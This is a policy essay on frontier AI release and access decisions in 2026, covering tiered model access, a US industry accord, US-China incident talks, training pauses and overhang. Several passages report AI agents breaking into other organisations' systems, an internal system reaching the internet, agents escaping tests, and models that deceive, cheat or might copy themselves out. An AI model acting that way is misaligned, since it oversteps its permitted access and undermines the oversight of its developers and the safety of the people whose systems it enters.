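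Deciding who gets a model is also a matter of foreign policy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a state's claim to inspect a model before anyone else from other groups' claims to use or study it. It warns that treating access as a security matter can lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. A foreign hospital outside Glasswing is like the defender in the earlier example who finds only 10% of the program's ten flaws. The hospital still benefits if a Glasswing member repairs software they both use and the hospital installs the update, but nobody in the programme will repair software that only the hospital uses.

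Anthropic's lead was brief on at least one test. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's 32-step attack, much sooner than Anthropic's Logan Graham had predicted. Mythos Preview may have stayed ahead in abilities that the test didn't measure, but anyone running a programme to give defenders a head start has to assume that the head start could last only weeks.

### GPT-6 Astra: one model with two levels of access

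On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later it began giving customers access, but limited the full cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's abilities and sold the rest, so that a law firm, for example, could use it for contracts without getting a tool for breaking into networks.

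This arrangement works only if the developer keeps control of the weights. Leicht notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train out its refusals. He expects officials to ask similar questions about commercial models, such as whether a customer might get around the filters or a competitor might copy the model from its answers. Companies can usually reply only that this would be difficult or take time, and he doubts this will satisfy an intelligence official.

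The clearest official response to Astra's own abilities came three months after its release, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reacted to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to review their old risk assessments. By then OpenAI had already replaced Astra and had little or no lead over Anthropic. *AI #195*, a November issue of Zvi's newsletter, put the new GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and three points behind Claude on another index.

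### Why did Washington change its tone in the autumn?

Several important agreements came within weeks of Astra's release, but they were reportedly made mostly for other reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Reported reason or context |
|---|---|---|
| From April | US stops the expansion of Project Glasswing | Access to Mythos Preview |
| By the summer | US delays GPT-5.6 and restricts Claude Fable 5 | The release of those models |
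| 25 September | US and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | Shared risks, including agents that hack websites |
| 29 September | US signs an accord with six companies | Agents that broke into other companies' systems |
| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China | His meeting with Xi, amid technology outages at home |

Under the White House accord, companies promise four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists these as technical controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also promise that their models won't hack into or access systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* links the accord to those incidents, not to the sale of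 Astra.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "super intelligence" accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, as did executives from AMD and Palantir. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that, according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law. The same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

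The accord names no common auditor or method of testing. So far, an AI company can choose both its auditor and much of the standard it is audited against. Companies also choose who audits their accounts, but the law specifies what those auditors must check.

The accord later gained some deadlines. On 3 December the administration met the signatories, who agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. That is four months after the signing. At METR's latest rate, the length of the tasks that models can complete would more than double in that time.

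Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" and on 4 October chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar arrangement for American stockbrokers. Unlike the force, the commission has legal powers it can use if the brokers' own body fails.

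In November the Justice Department formed a second task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters. In a hostile account, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Novak thinks companies will have less reason to please Trump now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress. The new Congress could investigate the companies' dealings with the administration once it meets in January.

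### A hotline without a definition

The United States and China had discussed AI before Astra. Trump and Xi talked about it in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan recalls. In September their officials held a first formal dialogue on AI while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the Washington summit that followed, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

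The governments described the result differently. China's foreign ministry called the wider talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House used the term "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also reports. This difference in wording matters less than the details neither side has defined. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who will answer at each end of the communication channel.

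The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, explains why a channel could still help. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and enter a Chinese power company's computers. China would see an intrusion from the United States, and it is unclear how American officials would convince the Chinese government that nobody had ordered it. A phone line would let them say so quickly, but the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe them. Records of what the agents did, or an agreed way for outsiders to inspect such records, would be more persuasive.

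In a speech before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). After the summit, he announced that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. Trump promised "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details about their contents or when the countries would negotiate them.

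Trump was also under pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. According to Zvi, the usual explanations were that AI had overloaded a system or an urgent repair had crashed it, with no attack involved. If so, some of the disruption came from heavier use and hurried defence. Better models could lead to either, but nobody has tied the outages as a whole to Astra or any other single release.

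Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is freer to hold talks because he is confident that America is ahead of China. This is somewhat reassuring, because in Fearon's model the state that expects to fall behind is the one with a reason to attack. But it may also mean that American interest in guardrails would weaken if China caught up. Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

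### Is AI drifting into the security state?

Leicht calls the wider process securitisation, in which the government treats a technology as a matter of national security and takes control of who may use it. He expects this to happen in small steps. After each crisis, an agency overreacts and has to retreat, but some of the new control remains. He expects that cloud companies will eventually need the government's permission to host a model, developers to release one and multinationals to send weights abroad, and that the government will often refuse.

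Governments have sometimes failed to restrict technologies, as the United States did with strong encryption in the 1990s. Leicht thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, expensive chips and investors who need the government's goodwill. The government could also use advanced AI to detect unauthorised development. But the government also depends on AI companies for its strategic lead and for much of the stock market's growth. He therefore expects a close partnership in which companies accept a good deal of government control so that they can keep competing.

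Leicht worries that secrecy will make the arrangement hard to undo. If officials classify information about frontier models, only people with security clearance can judge whether the restrictions are sensible, and intelligence agencies can then argue that nobody else is qualified to do the work. Independent researchers would also lose access. METR and Redwood Research examined what had gone wrong after the attack on Hugging Face, and Leicht thinks many people would have had much less trust in an intelligence agency.

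But he thinks the danger is real. He expects rivals and criminals to eventually have the abilities of today's best models, and he calls the case for government involvement too strong to oppose directly. He proposes spreading control instead. Civilian agencies would keep a role, Congress would soon pass a modest law, and independent evaluators would become good enough that the government has no reason to move their work into the NSA.

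Others put more weight on the need to act. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, complained that AI companies protected themselves like ordinary technology start-ups when they should have been preparing for foreign spies. After Mythos Preview, *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly argues that the companies' security doesn't match the danger of their internal models, which might be stolen or try to copy themselves out. Losing a model also harms people who never bought it, so no company has enough reason to pay for the protection everyone else needs. An opinion piece in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, calls planning against AI-enabled threats "a fine starting place" for a government that had barely engaged with the industry.

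There is a good case for giving defenders early access, but somebody has to choose them, and a company choosing alone may favour its customers and partners. The cases in which the US government blocked access are harder to judge. Keeping a useful tool from attackers is a benefit, but stopping the expansion of Glasswing also kept the tool from organisations with flaws to repair. Nobody has published enough about the applicants to show which effect was larger.

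Leicht's prediction partly came true in the autumn. Trump put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of AI, which is close to what Leicht feared. However, the accord relies on external auditors and may lead to an industry body, which is closer to his remedy. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing strong models in November, so the government had not closed the market.

### Whose position changed?

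The US government's largest gain in power was over its own companies. Before Mythos Preview, developers could decide when to release their models. By the summer, officials had delayed one company's models and taken another's off the market. The companies still have a good deal of power, because the accord they signed is voluntary, they can hire their own auditors, and they know far more about their internal models than the government does.

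Chinese developers gained influence without taking the lead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht says that a follower that stays four months behind the United States sets a deadline for defenders and leaves American companies only four months to sell an exclusive model before an open-weight one undercuts them. R1 appeared about four months after the preview of o1 and had both effects, although it did not outperform the American models.

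The countries' aims changed least. Trump said at the signing of the accord that there would be a winner and a loser in the race with China, and probably no second place. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition, and that America's lead was the best defence against Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks. None of R1, Mythos Preview or Astra gave any country lasting dominance. Rivals caught up quickly, so these cases don't show what a government would do with a lead of several years.

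## Does holding models back enlarge the overhang?

If a company stops releasing new models but keeps improving them in private, the release gap grows and the next release brings a bigger jump. Opponents of pauses therefore argue that holding AI back can make its arrival more abrupt. Whether they are right depends on what the pause covers. A company can stop selling new models, stop training them, or do both, and a government could also limit the building of chips and data centres.

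### The case for small steps

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment: it releases each improved model to the public and learns from what people do with it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. People understand AI better once they have used it, so a series of modest releases gives them time to change their habits and laws. The company also finds out how people misuse its models while the models are still too weak to do great harm. Millions of users will also try things its testers never thought of, which narrows the elicitation gap.

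In the same essay, Altman argued for building advanced AI sooner, partly because that would leave less of a "compute overhang". He seems to have meant the older idea of a hardware overhang, which grows as chips get cheaper and more plentiful. His argument is about when to build AI, whereas iterative deployment is about when to release it. One commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggested that he might instead have meant how much an advanced AI could improve its own design without extra hardware.

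Advocates of building sooner assume that the supply of chips will grow regardless of demand from AI companies. That was more reasonable in early 2023, when a leading training run cost tens of millions of dollars and a large company could multiply the run's size just by spending more. Since then, demand from AI companies, including OpenAI, has become the main reason manufacturers build the most advanced chips. A long halt in training would reduce these companies' orders, so fewer chips would accumulate than advocates assume, though existing chips would remain.

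### The case for holding back

Iterative deployment works only if people can recover from the mistakes they learn from. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it can't recall downloaded weights or undo a break-in at a hospital. Altman had moved some way towards this view by July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said on a podcast that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new abilities.

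The employees who want to keep the strongest models inside the companies would go further, letting outsiders benefit only through products for particular uses, such as scientific research or office work. Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the same view in more formal terms. The company thinks a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use of it than through customers' use. That comparison leaves out criminals who deliberately misuse a model. Holding a model back keeps it from them, but doesn't stop an agent from escaping during a test.

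### Three things a pause can stop

Suppose a company's internal models improve by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent trend for the best models. If it releases a model every two months, each release adds 2.5 points. If it stops releasing for six months but keeps training, the next release adds 7.5 points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro. Customers end up with the same model either way, but after the pause they have had no practice with the versions in between.

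If the company also stops training, those 7.5 points never build up in private, though other things may build up instead, as the table shows.

| What stops | Elicitation gap | Release gap | Adoption gap | What builds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | Shrinks for public models, but few people explore the new ones | Grows | Shrinks, then jumps at the next release | Unreleased ability |
| Release and training | Shrinks as people study existing models | Stays the same until companies release what they have | Shrinks | Chips and untested ideas |
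| Building chips and data centres | Little direct effect | May grow if companies keep scarce computing power for themselves | May shrink more slowly because use costs more | Better ways of using existing chips |

Chips and untested ideas make up a hardware overhang, not a capability overhang. *Taboo “compute overhang”* offers a definition that suits this case: how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. By that measure, a halt in training creates an overhang only if chips keep accumulating and companies can use them all when the halt ends.

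Even then, developers would probably recover only part of the lost progress at once. Suppose training stops for six months, and the stored chips and ideas let a developer make up 60% of the missing 7.5 points in its first new model. The 60% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. The jump is then 4.5 points instead of the usual 2.5, but the developer is still 3 points behind where it would have been. The six-month pause has therefore delayed it by about two and a half months. A pause would speed AI up overall only if it let developers recover more than 100% of the lost progress.

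People could also use the six months to catch up with the models they already have. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. She thinks people have "barely scratched the surface" of these models. If she is right, a halt in training would narrow the adoption gap more than any new release could.

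*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a forum post, describes the compute overhang as a foreseeable drawback of a brief pause, but presents the risk that a pause might never end as the greater concern. It compares AI with technologies that society has banned and may not permit again unless the bans become impossible to enforce. The two concerns are connected, because cheaper chips and better methods would make a ban on training harder to enforce every year. If the ban then collapsed, many developers might be able to use the accumulated hardware at once, with no company or government controlling the pace.

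### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI mostly paused training. It did so after the attack on Hugging Face, and Rodriguez reports that it also stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test Astra further. After an internal system reached the internet, it paused training from 20 September to 1 October. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that the company disclosed those dates on 18 November and now requires training environments for frontier models to be cut off from the internet. At 15 points a year, eleven days of progress is less than half a point, so these pauses can't have added much to the overhang.

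OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the case that opponents of pauses worry about. Customers expecting a new model in October got GPT-6.2 Astra in November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra began reaching them. If the models followed the trend, customers got one step of about 3 points instead of two steps of about half that size. Nobody has linked any harm to the larger step.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. In La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company's chief executive says it has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He says no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company has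 paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

The hold on releases widens the release gap, and the delay in pretraining limits how far. But Anthropic can still improve its existing base models with reinforcement learning and better scaffolds. The delay also lets rivals catch up. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so Anthropic's pause did little to slow the public's access to new models.

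Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Researchers can still use the previous model, so ability inside the company keeps growing, but each new model takes longer to speed up work on its successor.

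### What would build up under the proposals?

By the end of July 2026, employees of AI companies had published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reports 1,224 signatures and stresses that the letter asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Developing these tools would not in itself enlarge the overhang. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wrote in a post quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Companies could keep releasing models during such a slowdown.

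In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study how that happens and how to prevent it. This is a good answer to people who ask what a pause is for, and it implies that a six-month delay would be more useful now than three years ago.

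Whether ability would build up under Amodei's plan depends on what a failed check stops. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system of checkpoints, in which a model that reaches a certain level of ability must show specific safety properties before its developer can advance or deploy it. If a failed check stops further training, the release gap stays about the same. If it stops only the release, the developer can keep improving the model in private while preparing to retake the test, and the gap grows.

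In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. His proposed law would let regulators block either training or deployment.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

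log-perplexity = the average of −ln p

A lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, its own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%, and the model that began to produce important mathematical results scored about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%. He doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

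A limit of this kind would miss improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If he is right, a limit at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted most of the progress that OpenAI made up to late 2025. (Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.)

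The measure is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 25%. The first treats the word as one token, so its log-perplexity per token is 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, so its log-perplexity per token is only 0.69, although it predicts the word no better.

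Pachocki expects AI to discover much better pretraining methods, perhaps in 2027. If companies kept looking for such methods while waiting at a limit, but couldn't use them in large training runs, they might be able to jump a long way once the limit was lifted. Pachocki does not discuss what happens to new ideas and idle chips during the wait, but the series of limits he wants would partly address the problem. A developer that had met the conditions for passing 0.70 would have to stop again at the next figure, however many chips and ideas it had saved up.

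Paul Christiano led safety work at the US government's AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking for himself in his Hinton Lectures in November, he argued that companies should probably slow down now so that they can stop later, when it matters more. He told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed deploying it, there is a good chance somebody would steal or leak the model or the methods for building it. Waiting would then be too risky for the company. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

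On this view, the riskiest policy is to stop releasing models while continuing to train them, because a thief would get all the capability gained since the last release and defenders would have seen none of it. But thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that nobody could protect a model from a determined state once it runs in cloud data centres around the world, whereas a model kept internal has at least some chance of staying secure.

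Christiano's urgency comes from his forecasts. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He admits that any such number is subjective, and readers who find it far too high will see less reason to give up a year of progress. But the advice to secure the weights before making models more capable doesn't depend on that number.

The simplest of the four options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is for the US government to order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep internal. The group thinks the government could do this today with almost no preparation. Because the order would cover internal models, it would stop the release gap from growing, provided officials could tell whether companies were obeying it.

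### When is a larger jump worth the wait?

The number of people unprepared for a jump in capability matters more than the jump itself. Suppose a company develops three new hacking abilities, one every two months, and each leaves another 200 organisations open to attack. Once the organisations know about an ability, 50 a month can protect themselves. The company could release each ability as it appears, or hold all three back and release them together in the sixth month. In the last row of the table, it holds them back but warns the organisations about each one as soon as it appears.

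| Plan | Organisations open to attack in month six | Total exposure, in organisation-months |
|---|---|---|
| Three small releases | 400 | 2,400 |
| One large release without warning | 600 | 3,600 |
| One large release with early warnings | 400 | 1,600 |

An organisation-month is one organisation open to attack for one month. The large release is the worst plan if defenders learn nothing until it happens and the best if they use the six months to prepare, even though the jump in ability is the same in both cases.

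If attackers steal each ability as it appears, total exposure rises back to 2,400 even with early warnings, the same as with small releases. Without warnings it rises to 4,800, because attackers have the abilities for months before anyone starts to defend against them. A rival's release of a similar model would have much the same effect, so a company that holds a model back after open-weight models have caught up is probably protecting very few people.

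The example assumes that organisations act on a warning as quickly as they would after a public release. Supporters of iterative deployment can reasonably doubt this, because many people ignore a threat until they have seen it. The example also leaves out the useful things customers could have done with the models. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives this as a reason for urgency even while he argues for a slower pace.

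Some defences take longer to put in place than any company's pause in 2026 lasted. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* reported that US security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They did so after recent advances in breaking existing encryption. Banks, hospitals and governments use encryption in so many systems that replacing it will take years. A six-week delay would barely help them, though it might give a software company time to repair a single flaw.

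A delay is also useful only if somebody uses it to make models safer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes restraint in building capabilities from safety progress and risk evaluation. A company could hold a model back for six months and spend that time making it more powerful. Anthropic's transfer of 100 employees to safety work is some evidence that it is using its delay differently, but the transfer has to improve security or alignment before January for the delay to have been useful.

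## Should policy plan for abilities not yet seen?

A delay gives governments time to prepare, but they may not know what to prepare for, because nobody has a complete list of what today's models can do. The argument for preparing anyway has three premises.

1. AI models have abilities that their developers haven't found.
2. These abilities can surface faster than institutions can respond.
3. The resulting harm or shift in power may be hard to reverse.
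4. Governments should therefore prepare before anyone has proved that a particular danger exists.

The first premise is about the elicitation gap. The other two also apply to the release gap, because an ability a company has kept private can surprise outsiders as much as one nobody knew about.

### How strong is each premise?

A weak form of the first premise is easy to accept. People kept finding better ways to use GPT-4 after its release, as Clark had predicted in a remark that Willison quotes. But undiscovered abilities may be small or harmless. Developers have probably found most of what their models can do in programming, though nobody knows how much remains to be found in work that calls for judgement.

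Goemans and colleagues use the term "overhang cost" for the expected harm of failing to find a particular ability. They mention it only briefly, but it explains why the same standard of testing can become inadequate as models improve. If a tester misses an ability, and there is a 20% chance that a criminal finds it and does $50 million of damage, the overhang cost is $10 million. If a criminal has the same chance of finding a missed ability in a later model, but could do $5 billion of damage with it, the cost is $1 billion. Each miss is then a hundred times as costly, even if the tester is no more likely to miss something than before.

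The best evidence for the second premise is how long it takes to pass a law or build an agency. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) report that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They add that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws all take years. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in the two years that a government might need to set up a new agency.

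However, American officials called in the banks within days of the announcement of Mythos Preview, and were soon deciding who could use it. Governments can evidently act quickly when alarmed. Acting well is much harder without staff who understand the models or a procedure for dealing with the companies, so the second premise is more convincing as a claim about competence than about speed.

The third premise is true of some abilities and false of others. A software company can repair a flaw, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread, or weights that people have downloaded. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders. So far, no release has given a country or company lasting dominance. But a government preparing for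 an unknown ability can't tell in advance whether the premise will hold for it.

The conclusion doesn't require certainty about any of the premises. If each has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all three are true with a probability of about 34%, which is high enough to justify some preparation. How much depends on what the preparation costs. Let p be the chance that a dangerous ability surfaces before an unprepared government could deal with it, s the harm that preparation would then prevent, c the cost of preparing, and h any harm that the preparation itself does. Preparing is worthwhile if

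p × s > c + h

An institute that tests models costs money but does little harm, so h is small. A ban on open-weight models would cost the government little, but h would include the loss of all the useful work people could have done with them. The same fear of unseen abilities can therefore justify the institute without justifying the ban.

Winter and Bullock take the argument about c to its extreme. They think AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a government should pay for almost any measure that might help, even one with a 95% chance of wasting the money. But anyone who fears a large enough catastrophe can use the same reasoning to demand unlimited funds. Governments also run short of capable staff long before they run out of money. Winter and Bullock do take h seriously, though, so they oppose strict rules for now.

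Winter and Bullock conclude that a government should expect large changes without trying to guess the details. They give one example of expecting too little change and one of planning for the wrong details. The International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

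### Prepare what, exactly?

Amodei's position is more cautious than the four-step argument. He thinks it was right to ask companies only for transparency while the risks were unclear, because detailed rules would probably have missed the main dangers. Anthropic had the same problem with its voluntary safety policy. He warns that when companies must comply with a fixed list, they can spend 95% of their effort on minor requirements, while the list turns out to omit some of the biggest risks.

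He now wants binding rules because he thinks Mythos Preview proved that the cyber risks are real. Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary soon, but he doesn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves" by legislating too early. He is therefore asking governments to act on proof for cyberattacks, and to prepare before proof only by laying foundations for dealing with later dangers.

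Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that this gradual approach is inconsistent with Amodei's forecasts. It discusses an earlier essay in which he recommended starting with transparency laws while expecting very powerful AI in one or two years. If he is right about the timing, a government that gathers evidence before legislating may finish too late. His June proposals go further, but he still thinks policy is at least a year behind the technology.

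In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues for preparing institutions instead of rules. He expects a gap of some years between AI that matches people at most economic work and AI that far surpasses them, and he thinks governments will make their most important decisions in that period. Nobody knows enough about the later systems to write good policy for them today. But the earlier systems could leave governments badly placed to make those decisions, by putting many office workers out of a job, making countries without access feel threatened, and changing things faster than officials can follow.

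Leicht therefore recommends work on the labour market, on fair access to AI across countries, and on governments' understanding of the technology. His advice doesn't depend on anyone finding a hidden ability, but it does assume that governments will have those years, and he concedes that the argument won't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion.

### Four objections and the replies

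A claim that a model has undiscovered dangerous abilities is hard to refute, because a believer can always reply that a tester who found nothing didn't look hard enough. It is better to ask, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For example, could five engineers with $100,000 use it to break into a particular kind of industrial control system within three months? A team can try this, and if it fails, that counts against the claim, at least for attackers with a similar budget.

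In 2019 OpenAI, where Clark then worked, at first released only part of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) found that all of this had happened, but mostly with much better models, later than expected and with less severe effects. OpenAI hadn't listed the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing poor-quality text to make money. OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news but not on impersonation, and Clark thinks people would have found its warnings easier to judge if it had tested each one.

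The second objection is that many of the people making the argument sell AI. Clark and Amodei work for Anthropic, and nine of the eleven researchers on the paper by Goemans and colleagues work for Google DeepMind. A warning about a model's hidden power also advertises the model, and expensive safety rules can keep smaller competitors out. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could favour established companies. Amodei replies that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and his proposal would let the government block his own company's products. Some of the evidence comes from elsewhere, since AISI ran its own cyber tests and Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems. But Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 410* that when officials deal with companies directly, the companies can assign far more people to a negotiation than a government can, and have all the best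 information.

Third, a government that gets new powers may never give them up. Clark wrote in 2024 that "policy is a ratchet" and that whatever power people give governments today is the least those governments will have in future. This put him increasingly at odds with proposals for AI licences, worldwide pauses and new agencies that could slow model releases. He also thought that holding back GPT-2 had backfired by provoking other developers to copy the model. Controls also become harder to maintain as costs fall. He estimated that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later.

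Governments do sometimes drop or loosen regulation. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring the developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests to the government, but officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Congress also removed much of the federal control over airlines in 1978. Laws are usually harder to undo than executive orders, so Clark's warning applies better to them.

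Government power can also grow in ways that are hard to reverse when policymakers wait, as the US government's improvised control over Project Glasswing showed. A modest law passed in advance, with clear limits and an expiry date, might leave officials with less power than an emergency would.

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. Their example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that people might want a government to be able to do the same things quickly in a real emergency.

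The last objection is that policy based on an extreme forecast is hard to correct. In the 2025 essay, Clark imagines a minister who is dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots when a young researcher arrives to say that AI may kill everyone within two years. Other experts tell the minister that AI is mostly hype, or that the government should leave it alone. Any response takes staff away from other work and makes somebody angry. If the response succeeds, the catastrophe, which most people never believed in, doesn't happen. Clark concludes that it is very hard to know whether the minister did any good.

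If ministers can't tell whether a policy worked, they won't know when to change it, so they have reason to prefer policies that produce evidence along the way or would be useful even if the forecast is wrong. Clark's favourite policy is an example. OpenAI recommended alongside GPT-2 that governments systematically measure what AI can do and how it affects society. Clark still supports this, and calls such ideas "robustly good in all futures".

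### Comparing the measures

The table applies the last two objections to eight measures. The entries in the third and fourth columns are rough judgements.

| Measure | Gap it addresses | Usefulness if few hidden abilities exist | Difficulty of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation and repeated tests | Elicitation | More accurate scores | Low |
| Disclosure of internal use | Release | Evidence about known risks | Moderate, if it takes a new law |
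| Embedded outside evaluators | Elicitation and release | A check on companies' claims | Low while companies volunteer |
| Early access for defenders | Release | Repair of ordinary flaws | Low |
| State expertise and computing | Elicitation and release | Better regulation and purchasing | Moderate |
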